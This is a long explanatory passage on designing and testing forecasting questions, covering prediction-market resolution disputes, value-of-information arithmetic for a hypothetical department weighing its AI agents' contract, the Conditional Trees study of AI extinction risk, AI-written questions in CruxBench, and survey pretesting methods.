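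Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reports that the disputed market would resolve Yes if anyone photographed or filmed Zelenskyy "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025, according to "a consensus of credible reporting". He went to a NATO summit on 24 June in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Several headlines and a community-run Polymarket account called the outfit a suit.

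Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a blockchain system whose token-holders vote on the answer. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes, each with more than 92% of the voting power against Yes, and a final answer of No on 8 July. By then traders had bought and sold $242 million worth of shares. Votes count in proportion to the tokens people commit, so 92% of the voting power may belong to far fewer than 92% of the voters. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that some losing traders accused large token-holders of manipulating the result. But UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, and most of the money was bet on the same ruling again, since Yes never traded above 20 cents in the final days.

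For someone who cared about peace, No was the right answer because the war was still going on. A judge who knew the question was meant to be about peace could have chosen No without looking at the jacket. But the contract didn't mention peace, so the voters had only the word "suit" and the headlines, many of which supported Yes.

A later market's wording, given in Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*, removes most of the ambiguity. It requires a jacket, trousers, a dress shirt and a necktie, and excludes the formal military clothing Zelensky had worn before. But the market is an even worse guide to peace, since he might wear a tie just to please Donald Trump.

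The dispute over Venezuela arose from a narrow definition of "invade". Polymarket's contracts on whether the US would invade by various dates required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Early on 3 January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reports that Polymarket ruled the raid out as a "snatch-and-extract mission". President Trump's statement that the US would "run" the country did not change the ruling. Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on the contracts, and one complained that Polymarket was redefining words at will. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* shows that the January contract, which had $8.4 million in trading volume, resolved No.

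A contract with different wording, on whether Maduro would be out of power by the end of January, paid out because of the same raid. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* describes one trader who staked about $32,000 on it at an average of 7 cents a share and made more than $400,000. The trader placed the bet hours before Trump ordered the operation, according to Michigan Public's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026). Someone who knew about the raid in advance could have made a large profit on the removal contract but still lost their entire stake by betting on an invasion.

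Polymarket's ruling on the invasion seems faithful to the criteria. The problem was the title, because most people would use "invade" for more than an attempt to hold territory. Metaculus's checklist warns against this kind of gap between a title and its criteria. Even with detailed wording, somebody had to decide what the US "intended". A company with staff in Caracas that followed only the invasion contract would have been reassured by a No for a month in which American troops attacked the city.

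### The department's question, rewritten

The official said that one leak of citizens' data would end the contract. Before rewriting the leak question, the writer has to ask her whether that includes a single misaddressed letter. Suppose she says a letter wouldn't change her mind but a leak affecting 100 people would. The question becomes: "If the department renews its agents' contract, will one of those agents cause a leak of at least 100 citizens' personal data between 1 October 2027 and 30 September 2029?"

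| Choice | Resolution criteria | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Someone with no right to the data receives it because of an agent's mistake, even if a clerk approved the step | Leaks by clerks alone, and break-ins by outsiders' agents |
| Threshold | At least 100 citizens in one incident | A leak of 99, and the difference between 100 and a million |
| Deadline | The leak happens by 30 September 2029 and the auditor learns of it by 31 March 2030 | Later leaks and later discoveries |
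| Source | An outside auditor who can read the department's incident log and interview its staff | Leaks that nobody notices |
| Fallback | The auditor settles unclear wording by a stated purpose, "to help decide whether to renew the contract"; the question is void if the records are too poor or there is no renewal | Any score when the question is void |

The official now has a forecast about her own agents that no longer depends on whether she renews. A leak can count even if the department never announces it, or if it takes as long to come to light as the Medicare breach did. The auditor has a purpose to consult when the wording is unclear, but can't use it to overrule clear wording.

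This version loses some of what the earlier one offered. Outsiders and automated verifiers could have checked a public report themselves, but now everyone has to trust the auditor. The auditor also has to judge whether a leak would have happened without the agent's mistake, which is harder than finding a press release. And forecasters may have to wait until spring 2030 for their scores, two and a half years after the new contract begins.

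## Calculating how much the question tells the decision-maker

When the official decides about the agents' contract in July 2027, she will have only a forecast of a leak. But she can already know the answer to another of her questions, whether clerks will miss more than a quarter of the false invoices that auditors plant in June. That makes it a good question for calculating what a proxy is worth to her.

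Let Q be the event that the clerks fail this test by missing more than a quarter. The target event U is that, without extra checks, false invoices will cost the department $10 million under the new contract. A second team of checkers would prevent the loss and cost $4 million. These figures are hypothetical.

### From the proxy to the target event

The loss can happen after a failed test or after a passed one. The probability of a failed test followed by a loss is P(Q) × P(U | Q), where P(U | Q) means the probability of U if Q happens. Adding the other route gives

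P(U) = P(U | Q) · P(Q) + P(U | not Q) · P(not Q)

Suppose forecasters give the clerks a 30% chance of failing. The official's advisers think a loss is 70% likely if the clerks fail and 20% likely if they pass. Then

P(U) = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35

The forecasters supplied only one of the three numbers. The other two, 0.70 and 0.20, are the probabilities of the target event U with and without the proxy Q, and the gap between them determines how much the forecast matters. If f is the forecast probability of Q, the formula simplifies to P(U) = 0.20 + 0.50f, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the estimated risk of a loss by five. If the two probabilities were equal, she would learn nothing about U even from a perfect forecast of Q.

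The same numbers give the chance of a mismatch. There is a 14% chance that the clerks pass but the department loses the money, and a 9% chance (0.30 × 0.30) that the clerks fail but the department keeps it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) describes software for estimating this value, as health economists do, but the official's case needs only arithmetic.

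With no further information, she expects to lose 0.35 × $10 million = $3.5 million if she doesn't hire the checkers. That is less than the $4 million they cost, so she doesn't hire them. If a clairvoyant told her whether U was coming, she would hire them only when she needed them, at an average cost of 0.35 × $4 million = $1.4 million. Knowing whether U is coming is therefore worth $3.5 million − $1.4 million = $2.1 million to her.

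The auditors' test helps less. If the clerks fail, her expected loss is $7 million, so she pays $4 million for the team. If they pass, her expected loss is $2 million, and she takes the risk. The average is 0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 2 = $2.6 million, which makes knowing Q worth $0.9 million. Replacing U with Q loses 57% of the value of the answer she wanted.

That percentage depends heavily on the price of the precaution.

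| Cost of the second team | Value of knowing U | Value of knowing Q | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.65 million | 0 | 100% |
| $4 million | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | 57% |
| $6 million | $1.4 million | $0.3 million | 79% |
| $8 million | $0.7 million | 0 | 100% |

The test can change her decision only if the team costs between $2 million and $7 million. At $8 million, she wouldn't hire it even after a failed test, because her expected loss would still be less than the price. At $1 million, she would hire it whatever the auditors found. Nobody could work out this range from the wording of the question or the forecasters' record.

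### Changing a link but not the forecast

The auditors' planted invoices may be easier to spot than real ones. An adviser who takes this seriously might put the risk of a loss after a passed test at 30% instead of 20%. Then

P(U) = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42

The expected loss rises to $4.2 million, so the official should now hire the team. Her decision changes because of a number that the forecasters never estimated. Their forecast of Q is still 30%, and they will get the same Brier score as before.

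The tipping point is about 27%. Few advisers could reliably tell whether a risk like this is 25% or 29%, but a small mistake near the tipping point costs little. If the true figure is 30%, not hiring the team costs her only $0.2 million on average. If it is 50%, perhaps because the planted invoices were crude, the same decision costs her $1.6 million on average. She should therefore ask her advisers for both their best guess and the highest plausible figure.

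### Why a forecast is worth less than the answer

Suppose recruiting takes so long that the official has to decide in April, before the test. She then has only a forecast of Q. If she already thought the clerks had a 30% chance of failing and the forecasters agree, the forecast won't change her decision.

With the original links, she should hire the team only if the forecast f is above 40%, because only then is 0.20 + 0.50f above 0.40. Suppose that before commissioning the forecast she sees a 40% chance that it will be 60% and a 60% chance that it will be 10%. These average 30%, as they should if she trusts the forecasters. She would hire the team after a forecast of 60%, which would put U at 50%, but not after a forecast of 10%, which would put U at 25%. Her average cost would be 0.40 × $4 million + 0.60 × $2.5 million = $3.1 million, so the forecast is worth $0.4 million. Knowing Q would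 be worth $0.9 million and knowing U $2.1 million.

Forecasters who always answered between 20% and 40% would be worth nothing to her, even if they were well calibrated. If the team cost $8 million, she would need a forecast above 120%, which is impossible.

If a forecast informs her about U only through Q, it can't be worth more than the answer to Q. The forecasters' written reasons might be worth more. For example, a forecaster might have found that another ministry lost millions in the same way, which would change the links as well as the forecast.

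### Measures that leave out the decision

Researchers who compare forecasting questions often don't know what decision each reader faces, so they usually measure how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about U.

One measure is variance, p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score that a forecaster with an accurate probability p should expect. Another is entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

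Entropy is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. The table compares both with the money the official could still save by knowing U, using the original links.

| Measure of what she doesn't know | Before learning Q | Average after learning Q | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.2275 | 0.175 | 23% |
| Entropy | 0.934 bits | 0.770 bits | 18% |
| Value of knowing U, team costs $4 million | $2.1 million | $1.2 million | 43% |
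| Value of knowing U, team costs $8 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | 0% |

The first two figures differ because entropy stays high until a belief is close to 0 or 100%. A risk of 20% has 72% of the maximum entropy but only 64% of the maximum variance. Learning Q moves the official's belief to 70% or 20%, neither of which is close to certainty, so the question scores lower on entropy than on variance.

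Learning the answer to Q is valuable to her decision only if it could move her belief across the threshold at which she would act, and it is more valuable the further past that threshold it could move her. If the team costs $4 million, the threshold is 40%, and her two possible beliefs fall on either side of it. If the team costs $8 million, the threshold is 80% and both beliefs fall below it, so the answer wouldn't change her decision. Variance and entropy are the same in both cases because neither depends on the team's price.

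Dai and colleagues point out that common measures can rank the same questions differently. One is the likelihood ratio, which divides how often Q happens when U is true by how often it happens when U is false. In the official's case, this is 60% divided by 14%, or about 4.3. But the ratio ignores how likely Q is. A signed confession from the supplier that its agents approve fake invoices would have a very high ratio, but asking whether there will be one is nearly useless if suppliers almost never confess.

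### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most thorough attempt to write questions with a high value of information. Its target event is AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each.

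Each interviewee estimated the probability of U and then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot. They started with events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, then moved on to later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree of the kind Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022. The interviewers avoided leading questions and left silences for the interviewee to fill. They offered $1,000 for an idea that led to one of the best questions.

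A team that included the interviewers turned the ideas into 75 resolvable questions, and each interviewer had the final say on the wording of questions from their own interviews. The writers' instructions were to give top priority to capturing the interviewee's intent and making the resolution clear, and to look for cases where a question would wrongly resolve Yes or No. Some ideas still changed a great deal. One expert proposed the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it, and this became a question about whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists.

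Seven official superforecasters and one forecaster with a similar record then judged the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For every question, they estimated P(Q) and P(U | Q), which together with their estimate of P(U) determine P(U | not Q).

McCaslin and colleagues measure value of information by how far each answer would move a forecaster's belief, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is:

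VOI = P(Q) · D(P(U | Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) · D(P(U | not Q), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability a is from an old probability b:

D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For the official, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.365 + 0.70 × 0.078 = 0.164 bits, the same as the average fall in entropy in the table above. The two calculations agree on average but can differ for a single answer. Dai and colleagues give the example of a candidate whose chance of winning falls from 90% to 50% after a scandal. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, which would imply that the news removed information, while the divergence is 0.737 bits.

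A forecaster who is almost sure that U won't happen has little uncertainty to remove, so every question would have a VOI close to zero. The researchers therefore divide VOI by the entropy of the forecaster's P(U), which is the most uncertainty any question could remove. For the official, this gives 0.164 / 0.934, or 18%.

They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the forecasters' average scores.

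| Question, shortened | Origin | Share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, will AI kill over a million people unintentionally, with an ineffective global response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, will AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
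| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platform | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass the Turing test in a well-known bet before 2030? | Platform | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Even the best question would reduce the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by less than a tenth.

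### How far to trust the result

The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. The researchers selected most of the 13 interview questions from the 75 because they had done well in an earlier round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Platforms also don't try to maximize value of information about extinction. One interview question that the researchers picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02%, below seven of the ten platform questions.

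The scores also depended on very few people. The 2030 question about AI keeping people from their money and votes averaged 3.55% because one forecaster's answers gave it a score of about 25%. That person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but that it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did, so the event accounted for half of that person's estimate of the risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005). Without those answers, the question's average would fall to about 0.5%.

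In the earlier one-minute round, the same forecaster's answers had given the question 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the forecasters' scores in the two rounds was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue scored zero for every forecaster in the first round but came second among the 2030 questions in the next. Some of the wording had changed, and 20 minutes of thought should be better than one, but a measure that changes this much in two months is a poor basis for choosing between individual questions. For the later dates the correlation was 0.99, mostly because one forecaster gave the same question a very high score both times.

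On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The two groups also found different questions informative. The experts gave the question of whether the world will still lack an aligned, human-level AI by 2070 a score of 14.7%, compared with 0.37% from the superforecasters. There may be no single answer to how informative a question is, since it depends on what the person asking already believes.

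The biggest weakness is that nobody has scored the links. A forecaster who puts P(U | Q) at 10% will learn around 2030 whether Q happened, but won't learn about U until 2100. One of the two links can never be tested, because Q either happens or it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the forecasters again when the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they expected to. That would test how well forecasters predict their own updates, but a forecaster could pass and still be wrong about extinction.

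Researchers can check whether forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known. The probability of U can't be lower than P(U | Q) × P(Q), because that product covers only the cases where Q also happens. The forecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey asked them to revise their answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies similar tests to AI forecasters, including to their forecasts of stock returns several years ahead. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which someone with inconsistent probabilities might accept.) Consistency doesn't show that the probabilities are right, though. The official's two sets of numbers, one with a 20% risk after a passed test and the other with a 30% risk, are both consistent but lead to opposite decisions.

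*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* treats how precise questions bear on vague ones as an unsolved research problem. It considers Bayesian networks promising. These are diagrams of linked probabilities, and conditional trees are a simple kind. In one experiment, 25 teams that built such networks with software called BARD did much better on three reasoning problems than 58 people working alone with ordinary tools. But some of the advantage may have come from teamwork. The problems also resembled logic puzzles, in which the information needed for a solution is supplied, whereas the official has no such information about her clerks.

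### Later studies and an automated version

McCaslin and colleagues called for replications with more people and on other subjects. A companion project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. *Risk Analysis* published a paper from the project in 2025. The eight forecasters in the conditional trees study had already taken part in this project, so their judgments in the two are not independent, and the project is closer to a second use of the same approach than to an independent replication.

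The automated version is CruxBench, the test in which AI models write smaller questions about events on a prediction market. Dai and colleagues compare the market's average price for the target event in the 24 hours before a smaller question resolves with its average in the 24 hours after, so no one has to estimate the links. The change in price shows how traders reacted to the actual answer, but not how they would have reacted to the other one. The researchers can therefore calculate the average value of many questions from a model, but not the value of any single question.

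Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 0.016 bits per question, compared with 0.007 for randomly chosen moments. Using hindsight to choose the moment with the largest price movement would have given 0.129. Much of that gap probably can't be closed, since some of the largest movements were noise or surprises.

Small changes in wording made a large difference to a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police announced two arrests, the market price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and DeepSeek's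 question scored 0.002 bits.

The stricter question scored low because it resolved after the useful information was public, not because charges are weak evidence. Someone who had missed the news of the arrests would have learned a lot from the charges. The official faces the same risk if she chooses a question that waits for an auditor's final report when the department will know the main findings weeks earlier.

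A price movement can also make a question look more useful than it is. Dai and colleagues gave three other AI models the answers to the smaller questions and asked them to forecast the target events. With answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped less, although they scored only slightly lower on the price measure. Many of GPT-5.4's highest-scoring questions were about public announcements or statements of intent, which can move prices without being strong evidence of what will happen.

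This method needs an active market on the target event, and no market exists on whether false invoices will cost the department $10 million. Past outcomes might supply the links if enough departments had run similar tests. Until then, the official has to rely on judgment, though not only her advisers'. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's model and putting in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. She could ask her advisers for both links along with the forecast. A clerk who knows how crude the planted invoices are could then tell her that 20% is too low.

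## Testing a question before anyone forecasts it

The department's question about a data leak may not resolve until spring 2030, and it would be bad to discover only then that the question missed what the official wanted to know. Survey organisations run a similar risk when they send a new questionnaire to thousands of people, so they first try the questions on a few people, which they call pretesting. Researchers have compared pretesting methods for decades, and a forecasting team can borrow from their work.

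### How survey researchers test questions

In a traditional pretest, interviewers try out the questionnaire on a small group before the survey and then report what went wrong. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, point out that this can easily miss misunderstandings. A respondent who has misread a question often answers it without hesitating, so the interviewer has nothing to report.

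In a cognitive interview, people either think aloud as they work out an answer or respond to probes, such as being asked what a word meant to them. William Belson developed an early version in the 1960s. The day after a survey in London, his interviewers went back to respondents and asked what they had thought a question meant, then how they had arrived at their answer. Interviewers now usually do this in the same session, because people are poor at reconstructing what they were thinking the day before.

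A cognitive interview can reveal both a misunderstanding and its cause, but a handful of interviews will miss many problems. For *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), Blair, Conrad and colleagues took 60 questions from established surveys, deliberately damaged the wording of each, and ran 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. When they drew smaller samples from the 90, 5 interviews revealed an average of 46 problems, 15 revealed 93, and 50 revealed 169. Researchers commonly run only 5 to 15 interviews. Small samples did catch a large share of the problems that experts rated most serious.

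Interviewers can also create problems. Presser and colleagues describe an analysis by Paul Beatty in which people had more trouble choosing an answer after an interviewer asked them to elaborate. In the journal *methods, data, analyses* (2025), Conrad, Davis and colleagues warn that probing can promote acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests.

Expert review is quicker and needs no respondents. Specialists read the draft and mark anything that could go wrong, but they can't see whether it does. A checklist makes the review more thorough, but it can flag too many questions to be useful. In *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) had three organisations test 83 questions. Researchers who used a checklist of 26 possible faults flagged 98% of the questions, so they couldn't tell which to fix first. With informal review or cognitive interviews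 they flagged about half, but these two methods often picked out different questions, with a correlation of only 0.27.

In a split-sample experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different wordings of a question, as Pew did when it compared "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism." The experiment shows how much the wording changes the answers, but not which wording is closer to what the researchers meant. If the versions differ in several ways, it also doesn't show which difference mattered.

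Web probing puts the probes into an online survey. In *Testing the Validity of Gender Ideology Items by Implementing Probing Questions*, Behr, Braun and colleagues (2013) asked 1,023 people in Germany whether men and women should share housework and childcare equally, then asked them to explain their choice in writing. About 82% gave a usable explanation. Some people who disagreed wrote that each couple must decide for themselves, so disagreement didn't always mean support for traditional roles. With this many respondents, researchers can estimate how common a misreading is, but a fixed web form can't follow up on a vague explanation. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes chatbots that could help by writing a new probe in response to each answer.

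### How well the tests predict errors

Presser and colleagues report a follow-up to the study of 83 questions. Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis rewrote the 12 questions that the three methods had flagged most consistently, then randomly assigned people in a real survey to the old or new wording. The pretests had predicted well which questions would cause trouble, but the rewritten questions generally did no better than the originals, and interviewers found them harder to administer. The researchers had not pretested the new wording. A forecasting team that rewrites a faulty question should therefore test the new version too.

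Studies have reached different conclusions about which method best predicts bad answers. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, tested 15 questions using expert reviews, cognitive interviews and large web surveys. They measured a question's validity by how strongly its answers correlated with those to a related question. For example, people who say their neighbours are helpful should tend to rate the neighbourhood highly. Questions that caused more problems in cognitive interviews had lower validity (a correlation of −0.56). Questions that experts rated worse had slightly higher validity (0.33), but with only 15 questions, that result could easily be due to chance.

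Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, found nearly the opposite for questions whose answers researchers had checked against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% for cognitive interviews and 41% for both together. But when Maitland tried to predict problems during the survey, such as requests for clarification or missing answers, cognitive interviews were often among the best methods.

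Some of the disagreement probably arises because people applying the same method notice different things. In Yan and colleagues' study, interviewers' findings about which questions caused problems correlated at only 0.14 to 0.33. The experts agreed only slightly more, with a median correlation of 0.36. A forecasting team that has one colleague review its questions will mostly learn what that colleague tends to notice, so it would do better to use several people and at least two methods.

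### Language models as test respondents

A language model can play the respondent at almost no cost. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this in and around Baltimore in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They gave GPT-4.1 the background of each of 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model answered 22 new questions in the role of that person. The team registered its predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorized the results.

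The model was good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers (a rank correlation of 0.71) and even better at predicting which would divide city residents from those in the surrounding county (0.88). But it was poor at predicting which questions people would disagree about most (0.31). Two random halves of the real respondents matched each other at 0.92 on this measure, so the low correlation came from the model's errors rather than survey noise. Its simulated people also agreed too much, with an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real people. Training the model on earlier survey answers raised the correlation for disagreement to 0.44, but the simulated people still disagreed too little.

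GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. A more basic limitation for forecasters is that Bafna and colleagues tested whether a model can predict answers, not whether it can detect when respondents misunderstand a question. A model could correctly predict the average answer to a question that half the respondents misread.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) uses simulated answers to improve a questionnaire but keeps them out of the final data. Forecasters could adopt a similar rule. They might find good questions to ask the official by using a model that imitates her, but they shouldn't count the model's replies as hers.

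### Four checks on a forecasting question

The checks in the following table adapt established methods to forecasting. The first three methods in the middle column come from survey research, and the fourth from decision analysis. The forecasting versions in the right-hand column are proposals.

| Check | Established method | Proposal for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruct the request | Asking respondents what a question meant to them | Asking a reader what the principal wanted to know |
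| 2. Compare versions | Randomly assigning people to different wordings | Comparing the spread of forecasts across versions with the spread within each version |
| 3. Judge invented futures | Asking people to classify short invented cases, called vignettes | Comparing the principal's verdicts with those of the resolution criteria |
| 4. Plan for each answer | Calculating the value of information, which requires knowing what each answer would change | Asking the principal what she would do after each answer |

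For the first check, the team gives the finished question to several readers who have never seen the request and asks each of them what the principal wanted to know and why. The principal then compares their replies with what she meant. The writer shouldn't make this comparison, because he may have misunderstood her.

The department's first question, about governments confirming intrusions, would probably fail the test. Readers would guess that someone was worried about hackers, but few would guess that a department was deciding whether to rely on its own agents. The rewritten leak question should do better, but before testing it the team would have to remove the phrase "to help decide whether to renew the contract" from its criteria, because that phrase gives away the answer.

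Translators use a similar check called back-translation, in which a second person translates a text back into the original language. Presser and colleagues report that some specialists consider this inadequate and want people to assess the translated text directly. Reconstruction has the same weakness, because a reader can easily guess that the official is worried about leaks even if the threshold is a thousand times too high. A useful question can also fail the check. Trade with China may be a reasonable indicator of military tension, but nobody would guess from a question about trade that the principal wanted to know about military tension. If the question belongs to a set, readers should therefore see the whole set.

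### Comparing several versions

For the second check, several people or AI systems each turn the same request into a question without seeing each other's work. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each version. If the forecasts differ widely, the wording matters a great deal, and the principal should know that before relying on any one version.

Each forecaster should see only one version. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, explain that people expect each new question to ask for new information. For example, people who have just rated their marriage may take a question about their life as a whole to mean their life apart from the marriage. Forecasters who saw two similar leak questions might exaggerate the difference between them.

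Suppose four writers hear only that the official is worried about leaks of citizens' data, and each writes a version of the question. The team then randomly assigns five forecasters to each version. Every version assumes that the department renews the contract, and all the figures are invented.

| Version | Five forecasts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A. An auditor finds that an agent leaked at least 100 citizens' data | 6%, 8%, 10%, 11%, 15% | 10% |
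| B. The department publicly reports a leak caused by an agent | 2%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 7% | 4% |
| C. An agent sends any citizen's data to the wrong person | 40%, 48%, 55%, 62%, 70% | 55% |
| D. A regulator fines the department for a leak caused by an agent | 1%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 6% | 3% |

The four averages have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 25 percentage points. Among forecasters who saw the same version, it is typically about 6 points. Some of the variation between averages is chance, because each average comes from only five people. If the wording made no difference, the averages' standard deviation would be about 6/√5, or 3 points. So in this example, the wording affects the forecasts far more than the choice of forecaster does.

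The team should ask the official about the differences between the four versions rather than average them, because the average, 18%, isn't the probability of anything she asked about. Version C raises the question of whether one misaddressed letter counts. The writer in the earlier example thought to ask her that, and she said it didn't, but this check would alert a writer who hadn't thought of it. The gap between A and B suggests that forecasters expect the department to keep some leaks quiet, though B also differs from A in having no threshold. To find out which difference matters, the team could write another version of A that changes only the source.

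Similar forecasts can be falsely reassuring, because two versions can have the same probability but concern different events. If versions with probabilities p and q both happen with probability b, their answers differ with probability

p + q − 2b

Two versions of a question that each have a 10% chance of resolving yes might always resolve the same way, or they might never both resolve yes, in which case their answers differ 20% of the time. The team should therefore also ask forecasters how likely the versions are to resolve differently.

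The team can run this check twice, first with writers who have seen only the request and then with different writers who have also read the interview notes. If the spread across versions is almost as wide the second time, the interview probably didn't settle the important choices.

### Judging invented futures

Survey researchers use vignettes to find out whether respondents understand a term as the researchers intended. The third check uses them to test whether the resolution criteria match the principal's understanding. The team writes short descriptions of possible futures and asks the official whether each would make her want to end the contract. She shouldn't see the criteria first, because she might defer to them. Two other people apply the criteria to the same descriptions without knowing what she said. If they disagree with each other, the question is ambiguous. If they agree with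 each other but not with her, it has a specification error.

The team should include some futures that would resolve the question Yes without worrying her, like the spurious resolutions described earlier, and some that would worry her but resolve it No. The examples below test the rewritten leak question. The official's replies are again invented.

| Invented future | Criteria | Would she end the contract? |
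|---|---|---|
| An agent emails 40,000 benefit records to a marketing firm | Yes | Yes |
| An agent sends 150 citizens' names to the wrong ministry, where staff delete the file unread | Yes | No |
| An agent gives a woman's secret address to the former husband she is hiding from | No | Yes |
| An agent sends 60 people's benefit letters to the wrong homes every month for a year | No | Yes |
| An agent leaves 200,000 records open on the web for three weeks, and nobody can tell whether anyone looked | Unclear | Yes |
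| A clerk emails out 5,000 records by mistake, with no agent involved | No | No |

The third future shows that the number of citizens affected was a poor stand-in for how badly a leak could hurt them. The official had said that a single misaddressed letter wouldn't change her mind, but she was presumably thinking of a harmless one. The fourth future shows a different fault, because the criteria require 100 people to be affected in one incident and each month's mistake affects only 60.

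The official's verdicts differ from the criteria in three of the five futures with a clear answer, but that doesn't mean the question would mislead her 60% of the time. The team chose these cases to cause trouble. To estimate the chance of a mismatch, it needs forecasts of how likely each kind is. Let U be a leak that would make her end the contract, and Q the event that the question resolves Yes. Then

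P(U) = P(Q) − P(Q without U) + P(U without Q)

Suppose forecasters give Q a 10% chance, a harmless leak that counts a 2% chance, and a serious leak that doesn't count a 5% chance. Then the chance of U, a leak that matters to her, is 10 − 2 + 5 = 13%, and the chance that Q and U differ is 2 + 5 = 7%. The forecast of Q is close to the chance of U only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

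The writer could now drop the threshold for leaks that put someone in danger, count repeated mistakes as one incident, and say whether exposed data count without proof that anyone saw them. Each change gives the auditor more to judge. The team should test the new criteria on futures the official hasn't seen, because the writer will have fitted the criteria to the earlier futures.

In *Question Wording*, Lenzner and Menold (2016) advise survey writers to avoid hypothetical questions because people have to imagine a situation and keep it in mind while they answer. This is hardest when the situation is unfamiliar or far from reality. Invented futures are always hypothetical, but they can be short and close to the official's daily work. As in the interview, the team should write "undecided" if she hesitates.

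### Asking what she would do after each answer

In the fourth check, which takes only a few minutes, the team asks the principal what she would do if the question resolved Yes and if it resolved No. If she gives the same reply to both, learning the answer has no value for that decision. This is the case for the auditors' test of the clerks when a second team of checkers costs $8 million.

The leak question does badly on this check. It can resolve No only after the new contract has ended. It could resolve Yes sooner, but by then the department would probably know about the leak anyway. Only the forecast can help her decide whether to renew, so the team should ask what she would do if it were 2%, 10% or 40%. If she would renew at 2% and 10% but not at 40%, the difference between 2% and 10% matters much less to her than whether the risk is well above 10%. If she would renew in all three cases,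 she may not need the forecast.

Her reply is only a prediction of what she would do, and she may be wrong. She may also say, to sound responsible, that any serious risk would change her mind. The team can ask who would have to approve the cancellation and who would process the invoices afterwards. If she has no idea, she probably couldn't act on a worrying forecast, however accurate.

### When AI writers and checkers share a misreading

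AI could run the first two checks in minutes and draft dozens of futures for the third. But if the writer and the checkers use the same model, or models with similar training, they may misread a request in the same way, just as two teams of forecasters might both take "riskier" to mean "more break-ins". A checker that shared that assumption would reconstruct the request as one about security and report a perfect match. Five AI writers might all write questions about break-ins, and the small spread between their forecasts would look like evidence that the wording didn't matter.

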